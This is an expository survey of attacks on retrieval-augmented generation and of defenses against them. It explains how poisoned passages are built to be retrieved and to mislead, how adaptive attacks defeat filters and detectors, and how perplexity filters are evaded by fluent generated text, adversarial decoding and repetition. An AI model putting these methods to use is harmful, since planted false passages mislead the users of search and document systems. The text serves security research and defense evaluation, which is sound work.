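# Adaptive attacks on defenses for retrieval-augmented generation

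## How poisoned documents reach an answer, and where defenses intervene

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a search component fetches when the user asks. Developers adopted RAG because a model's parametric knowledge, which it learns in training, ends at a cut-off date, and because a model that answers from that knowledge alone sometimes invents facts. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity AI all use retrieved documents, and companies build similar systems over their private files.

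A grounded answer is based on retrieved documents, so it inherits their errors. Anyone who can add a text to the collection can therefore try to influence what the system tells its users, without access to the model. A text planted for this purpose is called a poisoned passage. Since 2024, researchers have published many defenses that aim to detect these passages or reduce their effect, along with attacks that defeat those defenses. How strong a defense appears depends heavily on whether the attacker testing it knows how it works.

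### One question through the system

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before anyone asks it, the system's operator has collected texts and cut them into passages. Three question-answering benchmarks recur in this field. The collection for Natural Questions holds about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, the one for HotpotQA about 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and the one for MS-MARCO about 8.8 million from web pages.

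An encoder then turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content lie close together. When the question arrives, the retriever embeds it as well and compares it with each passage $d$ in the collection:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(q),\, f_T(d)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and for texts (some retrievers use one encoder for both), and Sim is the dot product or the cosine of the two embeddings. The retriever keeps the $k$ highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 5. The system puts these passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

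No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. Similarity measures only whether a passage is relevant to the question, and a fluent false statement about OpenAI's chief executive is as relevant as the correct one.

The attack begins when the operator gathers the texts. An outsider can edit a Wikipedia page, post a fake news story or host a website that the operator's crawler picks up, while an insider can add a file to a company's document store. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, described in its source as conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add texts but cannot change or delete the honest ones, so the correct passage normally stays in the collection and competes with the false one.

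### The two conditions

A poisoned passage has to clear two hurdles. The retriever must rank it among the top k for the targeted question, and the model, after reading it next to whatever else came back, must give the attacker's chosen answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, write the attacker's aim as a product of two probabilities. Leaving defenses aside for the moment, it reads:

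$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr\big[P \subseteq R_k(q, D \cup P)\big] \times \Pr\big[y = a^* \mid q,\, C \cup P\big]$$

$P$ is the set of poisoned passages, $D$ the clean collection, $R_k$ the top-k results, $C$ the clean passages retrieved alongside $P$, $y$ the model's answer and $a^*$ the answer the attacker wants. The first factor requires the retriever to return every passage in $P$. This requirement fits InceptionRAG, which splits a false claim over two passages that mislead only in combination. It is too strict for an attack that plants five self-sufficient passages, which can still succeed if one or two are not retrieved.

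The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would rank at the top but contain no false answer, while a persuasive false text may use words that the retriever does not associate with the question. Zou and colleagues tested the two halves separately and then together, with five planted passages per question. The table gives the share of questions on which the system produced the attacker's answer and, in brackets, an F1 score for retrieval, which equals 1.0 when the top five retrieved passages are exactly the five planted ones.

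| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% (1.0) | 6% (1.0) | 2% (1.0) |
| False text only | 69% (0.48) | 100% (0.99) | 57% (0.36) |
| Question followed by false text | 97% (0.96) | 99% (1.0) | 91% (0.89) |

On HotpotQA, the false text could be retrieved on its own, presumably because it already shared enough content with the question. On the other two benchmarks, roughly a third of the final success came from the part of the document written only to get it retrieved.

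### The standard attack

The construction in the last row of the table is the black-box form of PoisonedRAG. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then has a language model write a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer. To test the text, the attacker asks a model the question with the text as its only context. If the model does not return the false answer, the attacker generates a new text, up to a set limit; on average, one to three attempts were enough. The attacker then puts the question in front of the text, on the reasoning that nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, checked the released code and found that it puts the question in front of every passage it inserts.

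With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, five such passages per question produced the attacker's answer on 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. There were 100 targeted questions from each benchmark, all with short factual answers, and without an attack the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of them correctly. Across eight models, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's output. This criterion is loose, but when they checked the black-box outputs on Natural Questions by hand, the rates changed by no more than five points.

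These figures depend partly on the settings. With five planted passages and a top-k of five, the context often contained only poisoned passages. When Zou and colleagues raised $k$ above the number of planted passages, clean passages returned to the context and the success rate fell. More elaborate systems were also somewhat more resistant. Self-RAG, in which the model is trained to assess the passages it receives, gave the attacker's answer on 77% of the Natural Questions targets, and an agent that searches in several rounds did so on 72%. Later attacks have assumed a weaker attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one poisoned text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

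PoisonedRAG became the standard attack for testing defenses, even though each of its passages begins with the question it targets, which is an easy cue for some filters. Nearly all of the 21 published defense evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used its passages or poison modelled on them.

### Where defenses sit, and what they read

A defender can intervene at several points between when a document arrives and when the system delivers an answer. Defenses differ mainly in which signal they treat as a sign of poisoning, and each signal is available only at certain points.

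| Point on the path | Signals a defense can read there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Who supplied the document; whether its claims agree with other sources and with earlier versions; duplicates; unusual embeddings | Refuses the document or lowers its weight |
| Retrieved passages | Perplexity (how surprising the text is to a language model); closeness of the passages to one another or to the question; contradictions between passages; conflict with parametric knowledge | Removes or reweights passages before the model reads them |
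| Generation | Answers that the model gives from each passage in isolation; how much attention the model pays to each passage | Takes a vote, or limits the pull of a single passage |
| After the answer | The model's internal activations while it answered; each passage's influence on a wrong answer | Flags the answer, or traces and deletes the passage behind it |

The system can also reword the user's question before retrieval, so that a passage tuned to the original wording no longer ranks as high. Zou and colleagues tested this with five rewordings per question. The success rate of their black-box attack fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The system still retrieved most of the planted passages because rewording preserves the question's meaning, and embeddings represent meaning.

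Most of the work has focused on the middle two rows of the table. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this a mismatch in their survey of the field, *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, because the lasting damage happens earlier, when a poisoned document enters the collection, where it stays and can affect every later question that retrieves it. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests five defenses, from question rewording to voting, and all of them start from a collection that already contains the poison.

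The imbalance has practical causes. A filter on retrieved passages has to check only a handful of texts and can use the question to do so, and an operator can add it without controlling where the documents come from. However, it has to run for every question. On an ordinary desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured times per question ranging from under a millisecond for comparing embeddings to more than seven seconds for checking every pair of passages for contradictions.

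### Static and adaptive attacks

Many of these filters compute a suspicion score $s(p)$ for each passage $p$ and remove the passage if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. An attacker who knows this can treat a score below $\tau$ as one more requirement when writing the poisoned text.

A static attack ignores the defense. *AuxBlocks* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, describes a static attacker as one who knows everything about the model except how it is defended. PoisonedRAG is static with respect to any filter that appeared after it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defense. The attacker uses knowledge of the defense and is bound only by the threat model, the agreed limits on what the attacker can see and do. If the defender changes the defense,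 the attacker can try again.

For RAG the adaptive objective adds a constraint to the earlier product:

$$\max_{P}\; \Pr\big[P \subseteq R_k(q, D \cup P)\big] \times \Pr\big[y = a^* \mid q,\, C \cup P\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(p) < \tau \;\text{ for every } p \in P$$

Zhang and colleagues express the same idea by placing a filter $\Phi$ inside the second factor, so that the model answers from $\Phi(C \cup P)$, the passages the filter keeps. If every poisoned passage scores below the threshold, the filter removes none of them and the attacker faces the same problem as with no defense. When a passage's score depends on other passages, as in filters that look for clusters or contradictions, the attacker has to keep the whole poisoned set below the threshold at once.

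The value of a defense depends on how hard this constraint is to meet. An edit that lowers a passage's suspicion score also changes its embedding, so the passage may drop out of the top k, and the edit may also weaken its argument. Kumar and Sahaym therefore count an evasion only if the retriever still returns the edited passage, the false claim is intact, and the filter lets it through. In one of their tests on medical texts, a filter they built missed every poisoned passage that reached it, but the edits had left only 18% of the passages retrievable, so the attack as a whole succeeded 18% of the time.

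A defense must withstand static attacks, but doing so does little to show that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" for defenses of image classifiers, because those attacks were tuned to defenses that already existed. Xu and colleagues found that few RAG defenses had been tested against an attacker who knew about them. The ones they name are RobustRAG, which votes over isolated passages, and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims at ingestion.

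### What the attacker can see

Knowledge of the defense is separate from access to the model. A white-box attacker has access to a component's internals, such as its parameters, and can use them to compute which wording changes move its output in the desired direction, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. Papers define these terms differently. In PoisonedRAG, both terms refer only to the retriever, and the black-box attacker cannot query it. In InceptionRAG, the black-box attacker has no access to the internals of the retriever or the model but can query the complete system and read its answers.

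An adaptive attacker can have only black-box access to a defense. Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own filter by submitting a document, checking only whether the filter admitted it, then swapping words and resubmitting it, up to 500 times per document. The assumption that attackers know how a defense works follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

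An attacker without access to the target system can also tune passages on a substitute. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, tuned their passages on one openly available embedding model, ANCE, and used them against systems that ran on another, Contriever. This is called a transfer attack. The term also covers tuning passages against one filter and trying them unchanged on a second. A successful transfer is strong evidence against the second filter, but a failed transfer is much weaker evidence in its favour, because an attacker who tuned passages against that filter directly would presumably have done at least as well.

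### The measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer, so it measures the whole path from collection to output. The other common measures evaluate only the filter. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that the filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean passages that it removes. Both depend on the deployed threshold, the suspicion score above which the filter removes a passage. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

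Suppose a filter scores ten retrieved passages and removes those above a threshold. The four poisoned passages score 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60, and the six clean ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.42. The poisoned passage scores higher in 22 of the 24 possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean passage, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes only one poisoned passage and no clean ones, so its miss rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is zero. With a threshold of 0.33, it removes all four poisoned passages and one clean one, so its miss rate is zero and its false-positive rate is 17%. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases, even though the filter is close to useless at the first threshold and rather good at the second.

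The filter's miss rate does not determine the attack success rate (ASR). The three passages that pass the filter at the higher threshold may or may not change the model's answer. If the attacker targets 100 questions and gets the chosen answer on 60 of them, the ASR is 60% regardless of the miss rate. A filter can also lower both rates by discarding nearly everything, which leaves the model to answer from memory. A low ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate or the system's accuracy on questions that were not attacked.

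## The precedent: defenses against adversarial examples

RAG researchers took the distinction between static and adaptive attacks from work on image classifiers, a field that has seen a long run of failed defenses. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for the classifier to put it in the wrong class. For a classifier $C$ and a natural image $x$ with the correct label $l$, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ such that

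$$C(x') \neq l \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A white-box attacker finds $x'$ by following the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error most. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back inside the bound if necessary, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

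### Ten detectors

Early defenders tried to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly. When most of those attempts failed, they turned to detecting and rejecting them, much as RAG filters reject passages. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers. Each relied on an apparent difference between adversarial and natural images. Three used a neural network trained to tell the two apart, and three used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its main directions of variation. Two compared statistical distributions. The last two checked whether the classifier's answer changed, one after randomly altering the network and the other after blurring the image.

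Some detectors failed even against attacks not built to evade them, because their designers had tested them only on weak attacks. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack, also not built to evade the detector, and the best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the attack images and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

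For an attacker who knows the detector, they added its verdict to the attack's objective. Against a detector that estimates how typical an image looks to the network, for example, they solved

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\big)$$

Here $\ell$ decreases as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong class, $\ell_D$ is positive only while the image looks less typical than the attacker wants, and $c$ weights these terms against the size of the change. The $\ell_D$ term is a soft form of the requirement that a poisoned passage score below a filter's threshold. Such attacks defeated all ten detectors, often with little extra change to the image. A classifier with an extra class for adversarial images had caught 98.5% of the attacks that were not designed to evade it. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about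 10%.

One principal-component detector worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the border pixels of those images are almost always zero and the standard attack left faint traces there. The detector relied on this quirk of the dataset and failed on CIFAR-10, where the difference it measured between clean and adversarial images disappeared. The question that PoisonedRAG puts in front of each passage is a similar quirk. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted it, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages.

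Of the detectors they tested, Carlini and Wagner considered only one not completely broken. It classifies each image 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack. They traced this to an objective on which gradient descent worked poorly, rewrote the objective, and reached 98% success. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times as large as without the defense, but they were still invisible to a person. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked much stronger than it was.

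### Defenses that hid the gradient

Other defenders changed the classifier itself and measured its accuracy under gradient-based attacks. When the attacks failed, the defenders concluded that the classifier was robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine such defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven had only made the gradient useless to the attacker. The adversarial images still existed, but the standard attack could not find them. Its better search methods broke six of those seven defenses completely and the other partly.

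A defense can deprive an attacker of a useful gradient in three ways. It can include a step with no useful slope, as thermometer encoding does by turning each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. The retest computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 50% to zero. A defense can also randomize its input, so that the gradient for one random draw misleads the attacker about the next. One such defense randomly resized and padded images, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random draws cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A defense can also run the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to clean the image first, fell from 46% to 9% accuracy.

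Some signs can reveal that a defense only appears robust, even before anyone has broken it. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed eventually, since it can replace the whole image, and a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. If either expectation fails, the attack is probably flawed, and the robustness measured with it is probably unreliable.

### Defenses that had passed adaptive tests

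In response, defenders began testing against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses evaluated this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from three major conferences and weakened every one. The table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images for five of them. The perturbation bound is the usual 8/255, except for Ensemble Diversity, where it is only 0.01.

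| Defense | Idea | Defenders' figure | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keep only the largest activations in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Combine models trained to differ in their errors | 48% | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Give each class a code that many small classifiers spell out | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference | Blend the image with random other images | about 57% | 44% |
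| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Use one detector per class | 55% | 37% |

Some defenders stopped their attacks too early. Ensemble Diversity's designers attacked it with 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 250 larger steps, which alone cut its accuracy to 10%. In other cases the attack had the wrong objective. The original attack on the last defense in the table was designed to raise the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. Raising every detector's score equally can achieve that without changing the classifier's decision, so the retest targeted one wrong class at a time.

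The closest precedent for a RAG filter is The Odds are Odd, a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how far the classifier's scores shift. Standard attacks leave an image either unusually near the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the predicted class, or unusually deep inside the wrong class. Both look abnormal, and the designers claimed to detect 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took a natural image from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched that image's, both with and without noise. The detector then caught none of the attacks, though it still flagged some natural images. An attacker could try the same method against any filter that looks for abnormal text, by matching the statistics of a clean passage.

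### Rules for an adaptive test

The first rule from this record is to assume that the attacker knows the defense. In the detector study, keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute model on half of the data, created adversarial images against it, and tested those images on a defended classifier trained on the other half. 98% of them succeeded.

An evaluator should also look for the component that the defense actually depends on. One of the thirteen defenses combined three networks and four scores, but only one score differed much between classes. An attack on that score alone brought accuracy below 5%. The attack's objective can be this simple, but the attacker must still measure success on the complete system and include any step that transforms the input in the optimization. Another defense compressed images before classifying them. Its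 original evaluation used attacks generated on the bare classifier and checked whether compression undid them. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack through the compression step, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published 15 for a model with no defense.

Finally, the evaluator must report the attacker's budget and not keep it artificially low. The budget covers the permitted change to the input, the number of steps and restarts, and the access to the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives the example of two defenses that are equally robust except that an attack takes one second on the first and ten on the second, which does not make the second safer. Carlini and Wagner recommend stating how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of natural inputs.

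A test that follows these rules is informative but not conclusive, because a single working attack refutes a defense, while a defender would have to show that no attack works. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks for each defense by hand.

### What survived

Adversarial training has held up best. The defender generates adversarial images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly, which amounts to choosing the model parameters $\theta$ by

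$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \text{loss}(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its results. In the 2018 retest, a model trained this way still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the retest did not weaken its designers' claims. Adding a weak defense to adversarial training could reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack but reached only 30% in the retest, less than adversarial training alone, because the model had trained against a weak attack.

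Certificates also survived adaptive attacks within their stated limits. A certified classifier comes with a proof that its answer is the same for every image within a stated distance of the original. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, warns against treating such defenses as immune to adaptive attacks and cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues as a counterexample. If the proof is sound, such an attack must work outside the stated distance. Certificates for RAG have the same structure, but their guarantee covers up to a stated number of poisoned passages instead of a distance.

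Since then, progress has mostly come from refining adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on a public leaderboard with 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, all tested with the same four attacks at the usual bound. It studies how much accuracy such models lose on ordinary images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to kinds of attack not used in training. It concludes that no current defense combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that process images and text.

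### The same test on language models

Research on language models repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

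The retest used automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Nasr and colleagues judged adaptive evaluation to be worse for language models than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Many defenders reused fixed lists of old attacks, and those who did run an optimizer usually chose a generic one without adapting it to their defense.

The attackers had large computing resources, so the results show that the defenses can fail but give less evidence about how much computing an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a defense offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. These results do not directly measure RAG poisoning, since a poisoned passage can succeed with a false statement and no instruction.

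### How far the comparison holds

An image attacker must stay close to an original picture, but a poisoned passage has no original to resemble, so the attacker can write it from scratch. This lack of a bound is a large advantage. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), which studies filters that screen documents on arrival, therefore measures the attacker's budget in documents. In a collection of 100,000, ten documents were enough to fill all ten places in the results for a targeted question. Ordinary, unoptimized prose that combined the question's terms with a planted claim passed the filter, and the model repeated the claim on 88% of the targeted questions.

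The attacker also benefits when the defender has no correct label to train on. Adversarial training depends on knowing that label, and for images the defender does, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. In retrieval, the defender has no such rule for deciding which of two conflicting passages is true, and the one that disagrees with the rest may be the most recent. Kumar and Sahaym's threat model excludes fluent false passages that come from legitimate sources.

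However, the need to make a false claim constrains the attacker. Unlike an image perturbation, which can take any pattern that works, a passage has to lead the reader to the wrong answer. A defender who can check claims against something trustworthy is therefore testing for a feature that the attacker cannot remove.

Retrieval adds a second constraint that image attacks lack, because the attacker's documents must rank high enough to be retrieved. Pathak and Sharma varied how widely these documents were spread in embedding space. A check for near-duplicates caught tightly packed documents, and at the widest spread a third of them no longer ranked in the top ten. At some spreads in between, the documents escaped that check and still ranked. Against three checks combined, the best spread left the attacker with about 4.5 of the top ten places, down from ten, so the constraint helps the defender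 but doesn't stop the attack.

Timing also favours the defender. An attacker targeting an image classifier controls the whole input at the moment of classification, but an attacker who poisons a retrieval collection has to write the passage before the question arrives, without controlling the question's exact wording or the legitimate passages retrieved with it. The operator can also change the filter after the poisoned passage is in the collection. The attacker can respond with new documents, but the old ones must pass a filter that the attacker had not seen when writing them.

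The last difference is how attackers search for an attack. On images, where pixels vary smoothly, simple gradient methods outperform people. Text lacks this smoothness. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable and found that skilled people often outperform automated methods. This makes attacks harder to automate, but it also makes defenses harder to test, because a patient person may still get past a text filter when an optimizer fails.

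## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter removes passages to which a language model assigns low probability. It does not check who supplied a passage or whether its claims are true. The filter can run when a document is added or after retrieval.

A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a passage $x$ of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

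$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

The term $-\log p$ is the surprise of a single token, measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. A perplexity of 50 means the model did no better, on average, than guessing each token from 50 equally likely options.

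To build the filter, the operator uses a small model such as GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of a sample of clean passages, then sets a threshold above nearly all of their scores. The system scores each retrieved passage with the same model and drops those above the threshold.

Perplexity filtering came from work on jailbreaks. According to *SafeAligner* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas proposed in 2023 using perplexity to separate normal queries from those with a machine-generated jailbreak suffix. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) assessed perplexity filtering alongside other simple defenses such as paraphrasing. Later papers used the same method. For example, *ArtPrompt* (2024) scored queries with GPT-2 and set the threshold at 175.57, the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in its test set, so that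 the filter would flag only text with higher perplexity than an ordinary request.

### Why it catches gradient search

The filter works well against text built with HotFlip, a standard gradient method. HotFlip replaces a document's tokens one by one, using the retriever's gradient to choose replacements that bring the document closer to the target question. This objective does not reward tokens for fitting their neighbours. A typical retriever's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and the one that moves the embedding furthest is rarely one that a writer would put next. The result is a string of unrelated words, each with high surprise.

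*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter against two attacks that rely on HotFlip, using 200 questions from each of the three usual benchmarks. One attack was the white-box form of PoisonedRAG. The other, Phantom, makes the system refuse to answer whenever a question contains a trigger word. The filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved poisoned passages in every case, and retrieval on clean collections stayed about as good as before.

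Gradient methods can also produce less conspicuous text. Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, alter a document's embeddings directly and use a second model to turn the result back into words. They report much lower perplexity than with HotFlip, because the second model was trained on natural documents. They aim to push useless documents to the top of the results, so the text can still be nonsense to a human reader.

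### Text that is fluent from the start

An attacker who wants the system to give a false answer can more simply have a language model write the passage. The model generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so the text tends to have low perplexity under other language models trained on similar data. The black-box form of PoisonedRAG already works this way.

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on text of this kind. Their attack, DEJA, is designed to produce a "soft failure", a fluent answer that discusses the question without answering it. Each document begins with the target question, continues with related vocabulary to aid retrieval, and ends with a passage suggesting that the answer is disputed or uncertain. A language model revises this passage for up to ten rounds, guided by a second model that scores how useful the resulting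 answers are. The objective has no term for perplexity. With Contriever as the retriever and Llama-2-7B as the answering model, DEJA produced soft failures on 97% of the Natural Questions targets that the system had answered well before the attack.

The table shows the perplexity that Llama-2-7B assigned to clean and attack passages, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper gives them. FiQA is a collection of financial questions and answers. The last column shows the AUROC for a filter that flags low perplexity instead of high, which is 1 minus the reported value.

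| Dataset | Clean, mean | Attack, mean | AUROC | AUROC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 (101.1) | 12.2 (2.1) | 0.548 | 0.452 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| FiQA | 20.1 (13.9) | 11.4 (1.9) | 0.197 | 0.803 |

On Natural Questions, the filter ranked passages little better than chance, although the mean perplexity of clean passages was more than twice that of attack passages. A few clean passages with extreme perplexity pull the mean up and produce the large standard deviation, while many others have perplexity close to that of the attack passages. A threshold that keeps most clean passages would therefore remove no attack passages. The filter did best on HotpotQA, but Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues judged that any threshold strict enough to be useful there would remove many legitimate passages.

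The FiQA AUROC of 0.197 means that a randomly chosen attack passage had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one only about 20% of the time. A defender could reverse the filter to remove passages with unusually low perplexity and reach an AUROC of 0.803. The reversed filter would do worse than chance on the other two datasets, however, so the defender would have to know in advance which direction to use for each collection. It would also discard the most fluent legitimate passages, and an attacker who learned about the reversal could write slightly less fluently.

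These figures show that an attacker can defeat the filter without trying to, since DEJA's text had low perplexity because a language model wrote it. They don't directly measure the detection rate for false claims, because DEJA doesn't attack the truth of an answer.

### Readability as part of the search

A passage that a language model writes for one question may not be retrieved for others. Optimizing it for a whole class of questions usually brings the strange tokens back. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced a method for generating text that both reads naturally and is retrieved for many questions.

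The method builds a text from left to right and keeps the 30 best partial versions at each step. A language model proposes the ten most likely next tokens for each version, which gives 300 candidates, and the attacker scores them all and keeps the best 30. Because every candidate token comes from the model's own list of likely continuations, the text stays fairly fluent. One part of the score is the average similarity between the whole document and a set of target questions. The other part is a readability score. The attacker asks a language model whether the text is readable and compares its raw scores $z$ for the answers "yes" and "no":

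$$s_{\text{readable}} = \frac{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}{z_{\text{yes}} + z_{\text{no}}}$$

The search stops rewarding readability once this value passes 0.05. At that level, three human raters gave such texts an average of 3.9 out of 5. The attacker only needs to be able to embed texts with the retriever, and one document takes under two minutes on a single processor.

In one experiment, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov added an optimized ending to each of 20 existing misinformation articles. They tuned the endings on ten questions per topic and tested them on ten others. With Contriever as the retriever, the share of test questions for which the article reached the top five rose from 4.5% to 33.5%. Attacks on a single known question have far higher retrieval rates, but the attacker here did not know the test questions.

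They also tested two filters, one based on perplexity and one that asked GPT-4o to rate readability, on adversarial decoding and on BEAST, an earlier method that produces gibberish with low perplexity. They set each threshold so that the filter caught 80% of the poisoned documents, then measured the share of clean MS-MARCO documents it removed by mistake. The readability filter removed no clean documents when set to catch BEAST, but 63.3% when set to catch adversarial decoding. The perplexity filter removed 13.3% and 16.7%, respectively.

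The perplexity filter did better than the readability filter against an attack built to look readable. But its false-positive rate of 16.7% is high for a filter that deletes what it flags, and that rate depends on a threshold fitted to the attack. A defender who has never seen the attack has to set the threshold from clean text and accept the resulting catch rate. Kim and colleagues used a perplexity filter that hardly disturbed clean retrieval. It removed 54.8% of the adversarial-decoding passages on Natural Questions, 61.7% on HotpotQA and only 21.0% on MS-MARCO. Its miss rate on MS-MARCO was 79%, compared with less than 1% for the HotFlip attacks.

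### Repetition

An attacker can also lower the perplexity of strange text by repeating it instead of rewriting it. Perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, and a language model predicts text it has just read very well, so the repeated tokens lower the average.

Suppose the tokens in the first copy have an average surprise of 5.0 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 148. If the second copy averages 0.5 nats, the average over both copies is 2.75, and

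$$\exp\Big(\frac{5.0 + 0.5}{2}\Big) = \exp(2.75) \approx 16$$

A third copy at the same 0.5 nats would lower the perplexity to about 7, even though all the strange tokens remain and the first copy is as improbable as before.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tried this on documents with hidden instructions for the model. To get each document retrieved, they prepended a string of about ten tokens, found by sampling many strings and repeatedly favouring those that scored well. Under GPT-2, 100 clean FiQA documents had a mean perplexity of 46.6, and 100 malicious ones had 154.1. After one duplication, the malicious mean fell to 14.4, well below the clean mean.

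These figures are averages, not detection rates, and the DEJA results show that average perplexity can be misleading. Chang and colleagues also state that the repeated documents remain as easy to retrieve. This is plausible because repeating a text doesn't change its content, but an operator who splits documents into short passages may separate the copies. A defender who looks for repetition can also spot it easily. The defender could remove repeated text before computing the score, or score the passage in pieces.

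The clean mean of 46.6 also differs from the 20.1 that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues measured on the same dataset with Llama-2-7B. The samples were not identical, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring model, so an operator who changes that model has to set the threshold again.

### Scoring the parts of a passage

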